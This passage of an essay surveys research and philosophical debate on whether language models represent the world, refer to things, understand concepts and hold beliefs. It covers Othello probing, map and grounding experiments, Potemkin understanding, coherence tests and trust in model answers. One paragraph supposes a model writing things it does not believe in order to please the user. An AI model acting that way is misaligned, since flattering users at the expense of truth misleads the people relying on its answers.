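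In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves such as "D3, C5". The network had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and they didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. For the main version, a program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

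To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activity. At the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% when the network had random parameters.

A successful probe shows that a network's internal states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, mud on a taxi's wheels might show a detective where the taxi has been, even though the driver doesn't use the mud to navigate. The probe may also be calculating the board position itself from a record of moves that the network merely stores.

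An intervention can test whether the network uses the information. Suppose that of three squares in a row, the first holds my disc, the second holds yours and the third is empty. I can legally play on the empty square because that traps your disc. The researchers alter the network's activity until the probe reads the middle disc as mine, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relies on this internal board, it should stop predicting the move, unless the move is legal for some other reason.

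Li and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06, and the network can't have memorized the legal moves for those boards.

Li and colleagues had labeled each disc black or white, and only fairly complex probes could read these labels from the network's activity. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that very simple probes worked when they labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by shifting the network's activity in a single direction. *Revisiting the Othello World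 Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to seven language models and concluded that they too learn the layout of the board.

This is good evidence that the network's states meet both conditions, at least for Othello. They carry information about the board, the network uses that information, and training presumably kept them because they improved its predictions. But anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position from a list of moves. Ordinary text is much less orderly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument may not extend far beyond games.

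### Maps and capitals

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geographic information in Llama 2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models tens of thousands of place names and trained simple probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the true coordinates of places around the world. The probes did worse on regions left out of their training, so part of the map may have come from that training rather than from the models. Like the first Othello result, this mainly shows that information about location is present in the models' activity.

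In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) intervened on a full-scale assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found internal activity associated with Texas, which the prompt didn't mention. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was using the Texas pattern to get from Dallas to Austin. The second condition also requires showing why training produced the pattern, and the experiment doesn't show this.

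### Connecting words with scenes

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a network learns to connect a word with the scene it describes. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children that included notes about what was happening. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn the connection between them. For example, if a note said that a child asked for a new book, the token for "book" in that note was as different from the spoken "book" as it was from "train".

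Wu and colleagues measured surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct word. For each of 100 common nouns, they compared surprisal when the notes mentioned the right object with surprisal when the notes mentioned one of the other 99:

Grounding gain = average surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object

For example, if the network gives "book" a probability of 0.10 after a note about a book and 0.02 after a note about a toy, the gain is ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6. In transformers, the gain kept growing during training, while how often the two tokens had appeared near each other explained less and less of it. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, showed hardly any gain.

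Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. A transformer's attention mechanism consists of many units called heads, and certain heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the notes to the point where the network was about to predict the spoken word. To check that these heads mattered, they switched them off and compared the result with that of switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. They also repeated the test with photographs instead of notes. The figures below are average surprisal late in training.

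| Scene | No heads off | Random heads off | Identified heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written notes (about 7 heads) | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs (about 34 heads) | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

The random heads are an important control because damaging any part of a network might make its predictions worse. Damaging random heads did worsen predictions in the test with photographs, but damaging the identified heads made a bigger difference in both tests, so the networks were using the scene to predict the word.

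It is less clear that this amounts to grounding. The "scene" in the first test is text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be seen as studying how models bind symbols to other symbols. The photographs avoid that problem, especially because the part of the network that processed them had trained only on images. But the results don't show whether the network's states are about books or only about the pixel patterns that books produce.

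### Good predictions from an impossible map

Other experiments show that a network can predict well without a coherent internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, and probes could identify the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90% of the time. By the standards of many probing studies, these results would count as evidence that the networks had learned the map.

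Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the map was coherent. If two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the network should allow the same turns afterward. If the routes reach different intersections, it should tell them apart. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. Their directions implied streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. When the researchers forced an unexpected turn about 1% of the time, the share of valid routes dropped from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

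A network trained on random drives did much better. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random games and drives explore unusual situations that skilled players and taxi drivers avoid. The original Othello network may therefore have represented the board clearly in large part because its training data was unusual. Human writing is more like the championship games, since people don't write sentences at random.

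In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fitted these predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Piantadosi and Hill had compared learning concepts from text to learning about gravity from the motion of the moon, but this network didn't learn gravity despite having plenty of data on planetary motion.

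These were small networks with narrow training, so we can't infer from the experiments what the best current models contain. But they show that accurate predictions, even together with a successful probe, are not enough to establish that a network has an accurate internal model.

The networks may still have represented something despite these results. A network can represent roads and get some of them wrong, as a navigation unit with an outdated map does. People also predicted the planets' positions long before Newton's laws, and their calculations were still about planets. The incoherence of the taxi map is a bigger problem. If the network treats the same corner differently depending on how the taxi got there, it may have no single state that stands for that corner. It might represent many short stretches of road but not Manhattan as a whole.

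### Are images and bodies needed?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If their arguments about fine-tuning and Othello work, images and bodies aren't necessary. To show that images aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. They doubt that its states have the function of tracking objects, because its training rewards only correct matches.

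This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. The Othello network was trained only to make correct predictions, yet they conclude that its states have the function of tracking discs, because tracking discs made those predictions possible. In the same way, tracking dogs would seem to help CLIP match photographs with captions about dogs. They could reply that CLIP might rely on superficial patterns in the pixels, but the taxi experiments suggest that text predictors can rely on shortcuts too, so researchers would have to test each system.

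Their argument about bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the developers didn't train the model on whether the steps worked, so the model's internal states are the same as they would have been without the robot. In RT-2, developers trained the model itself to turn images and instructions into successful actions, so physical success helped shape its internal states. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, train perception and action together. They agree with Harnad that learning from the results of actions can ground a system's states, but they don't think it is the only way.

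### Is the connection borrowed?

Floridi and colleagues reply that even if some of a model's states track features of the world, this tracking is parasitic on human text. They make the same argument about the photographs in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's connection to the world depends on people, but they treat how an internal state got its content as a separate question from whether it has any. Most people know about enriched uranium and Napoleon only from others, but their thoughts are about these things without anyone else having to interpret them. Their blog post also uses quarks and ancient cities as examples.

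But people also have first-hand connections to other things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on second-hand connections makes it substantially different from biological systems. The uranium example doesn't show that a system could manage with second-hand connections alone.

A program generated the Othello network's training games by choosing random legal moves. People invented the game and its notation, but the lists of moves didn't convey anyone's experience of a board, and the network still developed states that track one. That looks like a counterexample to the claim that everything a text predictor tracks comes from human descriptions. Floridi and colleagues could object that this "board" is only a mathematical structure, since no physical discs were involved. They would be right that the example doesn't show how a model could connect to Paris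 or to snow without human help.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Rhee accepts that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which comes from human practice through language, but thinks both conditions leave out too much, because reference is rarely a single link between a word and a thing. Since we can't look inside other people's minds, we judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee calls this wider pattern a referential profile, and argues that training turns the traces this pattern leaves in text into numerical relations spread across the network.

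This usefully corrects the idea that researchers should look for one "Paris" state. It also makes the claim harder to test, because a profile involves many abilities and a model might have some without others. An intervention like the one on Texas tests only one part of a profile at a time. To find out whether a model has a profile for Texas, researchers would need to check whether the same change also affects its answers about Texas's neighbors, laws and history.

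Cojocariu rejects derivative reference as a solution. A cat stalking a mouse is connected to the mouse without language, and a child is connected to cats in this way before learning the word "cat". Cojocariu thinks these connections come from an organism's own encounters with the world, and that language can only coordinate with them. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language.

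Cojocariu may be right that a conversation can't settle the matter, but researchers can also alter a model's internal states and see what changes. If referring to something always required encountering it, how anyone refers to quarks would be hard to explain. Cojocariu would presumably say that we understand quarks through concepts that start from encounters with other things. In that case, a concept can refer to something its owner has never encountered, and the dispute is again about whether a system needs some direct connections to the world before it can have indirect ones.

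### Content that may not match human concepts

Even if a model's states represent something, they may not represent what researchers expect. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a model's representations may be partly or wholly "alien" because its training is so different from human learning. A model might track features that help it predict text or earn rewards but don't correspond to any human concept, even though people wrote the training data.

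In the Othello network, researchers first looked for black and white discs because that is how people see the board, but the network's representation was closer to "mine" and "yours". That was easy to translate once someone thought of it, but other cases could be harder. Fine-tuning might produce a state that tracks something like whether a careful rater would accept an answer, which nearly always matches whether the answer is true. A probe trained on ordinary facts could then seem to have found the model's representation of truth, and researchers could tell the difference only by testing it on questions that careful raters get wrong.

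Agents also raise the question of where the content is. Suppose an agent searching a building for a fire extinguisher writes "second floor, by the stairs" in a file, and many steps later reads the note and goes there. In between, the language model's activity may not carry that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content in such systems belongs to the model, to one of its components or to the whole arrangement, and suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. The note is in ordinary English, but it was useful to the agent because the model could write it and act on it.

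## If a model's words have meaning, does the model understand them?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) imagine someone who speaks no French but pronounces French sentences from a phonetic spelling. The sentences may well mean something, and the speaker certainly has a mind, but the speaker doesn't understand them. Representation isn't enough for understanding either, as the example of the car's navigation unit showed.

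Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires. Some say it requires conscious experience, and others say it requires beliefs and goals. A third group says a speaker must share attention and motives with a conversation partner, and a fourth says understanding requires a set of connected abilities. A system could meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

### Hints of general intelligence

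Soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected short responses to it from nine philosophers. One of them, David Chalmers, found GPT-3's range more remarkable than its writing. As a graduate student he had worked in a laboratory that used letter puzzles to study intelligence. If "abc" becomes "abd", for example, what does "iijjkk" become? A fellow student, Melanie Mitchell, spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. When Mitchell later tried them on GPT-3, it gave answers such as "iijjll". Without any fine-tuning for the task, it did reasonably well, though not as well as Copycat.

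Chalmers thought GPT-3 suggested a "mindless path" to general intelligence. Its training only analyzes the statistics of language, but doing that very well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence. Judging by behavior, he credited GPT-3 with at least a weak form of intelligence. He was also open to GPT-3 being conscious, since he is open to a worm with 302 neurons being conscious. But he thought it didn't look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He called understanding "the big question", because GPT-3 never connected its words to perception or action.

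Chalmers therefore judged separately whether GPT-3 had intelligence, consciousness, agency and understanding, whereas Floridi and Chiriatti had denied it all four more or less together. He also suspected that systems like GPT-3 would force philosophers to divide up the concept of understanding and redefine it.

Consciousness is the hardest of these requirements to test for, and it isn't obvious that understanding needs it. A translator still understands French while she is asleep, even though she isn't experiencing anything French. This suggests that understanding is an ability, which someone can have without using it. Those who think consciousness is necessary can answer that the translator will have experiences when she wakes up and reads French, and that a model never will. They would then need to explain why reading well depends on those experiences.

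### Montemayor's standards for conversation

Carlos Montemayor, another contributor in 2020, thought that answering questions well was only part of using language. When two people talk, each notices what the other is attending to. If one glances at a kettle and says "careful, it's still hot", the other knows what "it" is. This joint attention helps them build common ground, the things each can assume the other knows. Montemayor added that language serves needs, and that only agents living in an environment have needs and care about satisfying them.

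Montemayor's *Language and Intelligence* (2021) turned this into a standard for distinguishing linguistic intelligence from clever automation. Members of a linguistic community never just match a query with a response. To count as intelligent and trustworthy, they must attend and act together with other speakers and have communicative intentions and motives that arise from doing so. Montemayor concluded that these joint intentions and motives "seem to be completely absent" from the way GPT-3 works. A transformer's attention mechanism is no substitute, because it has nothing to do with what a user is looking at.

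His verdict seems right for GPT-3, which could not perceive anything alongside a user. It is less clearly right for later assistants, because a user can send one a photograph of an engine, ask about "the loose hose" and correct the assistant if it describes the wrong hose.

Common ground also depends on keeping track of what the other person knows, and researchers have tested models for this with false-belief tasks. Typically, a character puts something in one place and leaves the room, and someone else moves it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false expects the character to look in the original place. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review mixed results, mostly from older models. On forty newly written tasks, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. But GPT-3.5 often failed when a small change removed the false belief. In one task,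 a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Even when the bag was transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model failed to recognize that the label would no longer mislead the character. Another group found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what such details implied, so the model may have had trouble working out what transparency implies rather than reasoning about beliefs.

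None of these experiments shows that a model has motives of its own. But a call-center worker who doesn't care about a caller can still understand the question, and someone alone with a copy of Euclid can understand a proof. Montemayor could reply that both learned language by attending to things with other people. That would make joint attention part of how people come to understand language, but it would leave open whether something could come to understand it another way. His standard is more convincing as an account of being a conversation partner than as an account of understanding language.

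### Agency without intelligence

In 2023 Floridi wrote that language models "do not think, reason or understand". He proposed that AI is instead a new form of agency, an idea he developed further in 2025. A sea wave has effects but can't learn to improve them, whereas ChatGPT can, because OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. According to Floridi, the only agents people had met before that could learn were natural ones or, as they believed, gods and spirits. He describes AI as *agere sine intelligere*, or acting without understanding. The proposal extends decoupling, his idea that machines can solve problems without intelligence, to acting and learning.

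It also improves on the comparison with a typewriter, because it covers what ChatGPT can do that a typewriter can't. Floridi thinks even "stochastic parrots" is only partly apt, since models restructure their training data rather than simply repeating it. He compares them to mediocre students who take a little from each of a dozen recommended references and hand in a coherent essay "without having understood much".

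But the students are a problem for his view. Floridi read many such essays as a tutor at Oxford, and presumably he could tell from what the students wrote and said that they hadn't understood. Turing noted that oral examiners use follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate has learned something "parrot fashion". If a tutor can tell from performance that one student understands Descartes and another doesn't, then performance is evidence of understanding. Yet Floridi and Chiriatti had written that remarkable outputs are no evidence of a system's true intelligence. If the same rule applied to people, a tutor could never conclude from what students wrote or said that they understood anything.

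Floridi could answer that the same performance is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. Suppose that 90% of students who understand a topic pass an exam on it, and only 5% of the others do. A student who understands is then 18 times as likely to pass. A model trained on thousands of similar exams might have an 80% chance of passing without understanding anything, so understanding might make it only about 1.1 times as likely to pass. We also know that other people have brains and childhoods much like our own. These are good reasons to give a model's answers less weight than a person's, but not to ignore them. The answers should count for more when the questions are unlike anything in the training data.

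If performance were no evidence of understanding, the remaining evidence would be how a system works. Floridi says that models work on the formal structure of texts, not their meaning. This is a claim about what happens inside the models, which researchers can investigate.

### Three grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding, based on what a model's internal mechanisms connect.

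*Conceptual understanding* involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in photographs. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum, the model output "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" in response to a question about its physical form.

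*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and tracks changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that tracked an Othello board. In a game's last few moves, the network seemed to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough once few empty squares remain.

*Principled understanding* means grasping the rule behind a set of facts. The example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 55 + 71 is 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. Researchers trained the transformer on some of these sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as a system that had only memorized answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the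 training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat numbers as turns around a circle. To score a possible answer *c*, it in effect turns forward by 55 steps and 71 steps, and then back by *c* steps:

score = cos(2π*k*(55 + 71 − *c*)/113)

Here *k* sets how fast the circle turns. The score is 1 if the turns bring the network back to where it started, which happens when *c* is 13. On a slow circle, 14 scores almost as high, so the network adds up scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Three circles, with speeds chosen for illustration, are enough to show the idea.

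| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −0.608 | 0.833 |
| 16 | 0.986 | −0.981 | 0.925 | 0.930 |

This is strong evidence that a network trained on examples can do more than recall them, but weaker evidence of understanding. A pocket calculator also applies a compact, general rule for addition, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its rule during training, while engineers built in the calculator's. But after training, the network applies its rule just as mechanically. Like the calculator, it can't explain the rule or use it to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days.

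Beckmann and Queloz are themselves cautious about large models, which use what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations showing that the answer ended in 5 and in 95. On logic problems, one mechanism follows the form of an argument while others respond to whether its content is plausible. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike the models, can override these shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things.

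### Potemkin understanding

A model might define a concept well but use it badly if the definition and the use come from different mechanisms. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, failing to produce the rhyme when asked to use the scheme, and then recognizing that its words didn't rhyme. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

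Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few of the possible questions about a topic because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and it could then answer every keystone question correctly.

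The researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could classify examples, write new ones that met set requirements, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example and then judged, in a separate query, whether what it had written fit the concept.

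| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in writing | Errors in editing | Disagreed with itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Overall, the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, as well as 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification because they doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1. They also doubled the rate at which models disagreed with themselves. The table gives the rates before doubling.

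*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes two good objections to the study by Mancoridis and colleagues. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. The study also gave no human error rates for comparison. However, the post is wrong to halve the models' error rates for writing and editing too, because the researchers hadn't doubled those. Some of the models' errors may also be matters of judgment. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about some of those.

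Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered the worry about definitions by separately analysing cases where a model had defined a concept correctly and classified several examples correctly. The model's later answers were only modestly better in these cases. So even without a human comparison, the results are evidence that these models had a patchy grasp of the concepts. They don't show that the models had no grasp, since the models made fewer classification errors than the 50% expected from guessing. The last column also shows that models failed in two different ways. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, almost never disagreed with its own examples but got more than half of the edits wrong. Claude 3.5 made the fewest mistakes in writing examples but disagreed with itself about 31% of the time.

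All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave newer models a related task, which included working out the rules of an invented physics and rewriting them in a usable form. In five trials each, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. In both of its failures, Claude stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting it. This resembles the failures Mancoridis and colleagues found, though five trials are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

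### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The speaker who pronounces French without understanding it still has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have any. They think there is strong evidence, partly from probing experiments, that models represent the world internally. But a belief must also affect what its owner does. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella.

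They consider two theories of what this involves. Interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald used, judges a system by its behavior. Representationalism requires internal states that represent things and help produce that behavior in the right way. Coding agents do fairly well by interpretationism's standard. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. A natural explanation is that an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. This is a problem for Floridi, because if interpretationism is true, an agent that pursues goals flexibly enough already has beliefs and desires. He would have to reject the theory or argue that current agents aren't flexible enough.

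Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and give several reasons for doubt. Agents get their goals from users, and they usually begin each session with no memory of the last one. Training may also give them only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than settled values. The point about goals seems weak, since most employees also work on tasks set by others, although they usually have their own goals too. Lack of memory isn't decisive either, because a person with severe amnesia can still look out of the window and believe that it is raining.

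Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, had described an extreme case in the *Philosophers On GPT-3* exchange. GPT-3 wrote favorably about science when a prompt introduced the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and unfavorably when it introduced the speaker as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. She concluded that GPT-3 had no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts.

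One possible reply is that each conversation produces a different agent, with its own beliefs and goals. An agent that plays chess on Tuesday needn't share any goals with one that wrote poetry on Monday. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and writes things it doesn't believe when they serve that goal. If the model is only pleasing the user, researchers should find internal states about science that stay the same for Sarah and Bob while the text changes, whereas those states should change too if each conversation produces a new agent.

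Newer systems are still unstable in some ways. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once on 91.3% of general tasks, but all three times on only 75.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 84.3% and 62.9%. Both models improved on their predecessors by both measures, although the gap between the measures widened. This is only indirect evidence about beliefs, since a person can also fail at something one day and succeed the next without changing their beliefs.

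*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to testing beliefs. It checks whether a model's estimates obey the law of total probability, which for two events A and B is:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance of snow tonight, an 80% chance of a late train if it snows, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its overall estimate for a late train should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. If it answers 70%, its estimates are incoherent, because no single set of beliefs fits all four. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold among seven leading models. Persistent incoherence was tied to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. A model might therefore have something like settled beliefs about some matters and not about others. People's estimates also break the laws of probability, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

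### Facts and the word "understand"

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can investigate whether a model uses the same internal states to define a concept and to apply it, whether a new prompt changes what the model represents or only what it writes, and whether the model keeps track of what a user knows. Whether a model has conscious experience is also a factual question, but researchers don't agree on how to answer it.

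Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People can know exactly how the modular addition network works and still disagree about whether it understands modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz say it has a form of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding a rule includes being able to explain it would say it has none. Both would make the same predictions about what the network will do, so they differ only about what "understanding" means. The same is true of people who agree that some future assistant has no experiences but applies every concept as reliably as an expert, yet disagree about whether it understands those concepts.

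Floridi's disagreement with Beckmann and Queloz is partly about facts and partly about what "understanding" means. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment counts against him if he means that nothing in a model responds to what texts are about. But he may mean only that such a response doesn't deserve to be called understanding, and no experiment could refute that. Chalmers's idea of breaking up the concept would help here, because one could report that the addition network has found a general rule, can't explain it and has no known experiences, without using the word "understand".

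## What does the argument imply about trusting a model's answers?

People have to decide whether to act on what a model writes, even if they never settle whether it understands anything. A lack of understanding isn't enough reason to distrust an answer, though critics sometimes treat it as one. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, but a nurse who reads 39.5°C on one is right to act on the reading because thermometers of that kind have a good record.

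A model's record of correct answers is evidence only about similar questions, so its lack of understanding matters when a question is different. A pharmacist who understands why two drugs interact can often predict what a similar third drug will do. If a system identifies the first interaction correctly for some other reason, its success is weaker evidence that it will be right about the third drug. A good answer to one question can be a poor guide to the next. GPT-4o, for example, could explain a rhyme scheme and still fail to produce one.

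An overall error rate can hide differences between topics. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask a model are about common topics, where 1% of its answers are wrong, and 10% are about obscure ones, where 41% are wrong (the figures are invented). The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%, which would badly mislead someone who only asks about obscure topics. Doubts about understanding are therefore a reason to check a model's record on the particular kind of question being asked. Floridi and colleagues similarly recommend trusting language models only in domains where the answers demonstrably stay within what reliable human sources support, and adding checks elsewhere. This advice doesn't depend on whether models understand, since it would also suit a new employee, who presumably does.

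### Taking someone's word

When a friend says it's raining, most of us take an umbrella without checking how often she has been right about the weather. We assume that she believes what she says, and that we could complain if she had made it up. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that asserting something requires a judgment about whether it is true. People base this judgment on evidence about the world and their own beliefs and preferences, and their choice of words partly reveals it to listeners. For example, someone who says "John must be at home" has probably inferred it without seeing him. Giannakidou and Mari think ChatGPT can only mimic such a judgment, because it has neither contact with the world nor private beliefs. On their view, it therefore can't lie or hold false beliefs.

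Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think a model's outputs are meaningless, raise a related worry but don't resolve it. If the outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony, so people who learn from them can't be doing so by taking someone's word. Readers who think they are might then have no right to believe the answer.

Whether they do seems to depend on their reasons. If Giannakidou and Mari are right, someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia because "the assistant wouldn't lie to me" has a bad reason. Someone who believes it because the assistant nearly always gets capitals right has the same kind of reason as the nurse. A record can also replace some of what sincerity provides. If a model's answers are wrong more often when they contain the word "probably", readers can treat the word as a warning, whether or not it expresses a judgment.

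### The charge of bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to calling a model's false statements hallucinations and propose calling them bullshit, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it to hide it. In a passage quoted in a Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

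Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which only requires indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a program can't care about truth and ChatGPT's designers built it to write text that looks like statements of fact.

This is a fair warning about sincerity, because a model's confident tone doesn't mean that anyone has checked the answer or would be embarrassed if it were wrong. The implications for reliability are less clear, because "indifferent to the truth" can mean either that a system doesn't care about the truth or that the truth makes no difference to its output. A working thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading still depends on it. The second kind of indifference, as in a thermometer stuck at 37°C, makes the reading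 unreliable.

A critic of the bullshit charge can therefore accept that ChatGPT cares about nothing but still deny that its output is independent of the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about fine-tuning supports this reply, because when raters prefer true answers, fine-tuning makes the output depend on the facts. The charge fits GPT-3 better because it had no such training. Another objection is that only someone who says things can bullshit. If ChatGPT asserts nothing, as Giannakidou and Mari's view implies, it may be no more able to bullshit than to lie, although the soft sense of bullshit might avoid this objection because it requires no intention.

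### True, or true in this story

Sobieszek and Price had made this complaint more precisely in 2022. They argued that predicting text rewards a model for being plausible rather than truthful, so a model like GPT-3 can't reliably produce text that is true of the actual world. They called this the modal limit, after the philosophical term for what is possible as well as actual. GPT-3 trained on detective novels as well as encyclopedias, and in the novels it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. To predict the next word, a model only has to stay consistent with the text it is given, whether that text describes the actual world or a fictional one.

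Sobieszek and Price again start from compression. Unlike sums, people's birthplaces follow no rule, so a model has to store them one at a time, and with limited space it stores them inexactly. Training texts also carry no dependable mark of truth, since a novel can claim to be a true story. They thought users therefore couldn't request the truth through any prompt, because "Answer truthfully" also appears in fiction, where it means truthfully within the story.

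They doubted that developers could solve the problem by labeling which texts are factual. Labeling would take a lot of work, and even non-fiction contains many sentences that look false out of context. Even a model trained only on factual writing might predict text better by learning what kinds of things happen than by memorizing everything that has happened.

### Hull instead of Prestatyn

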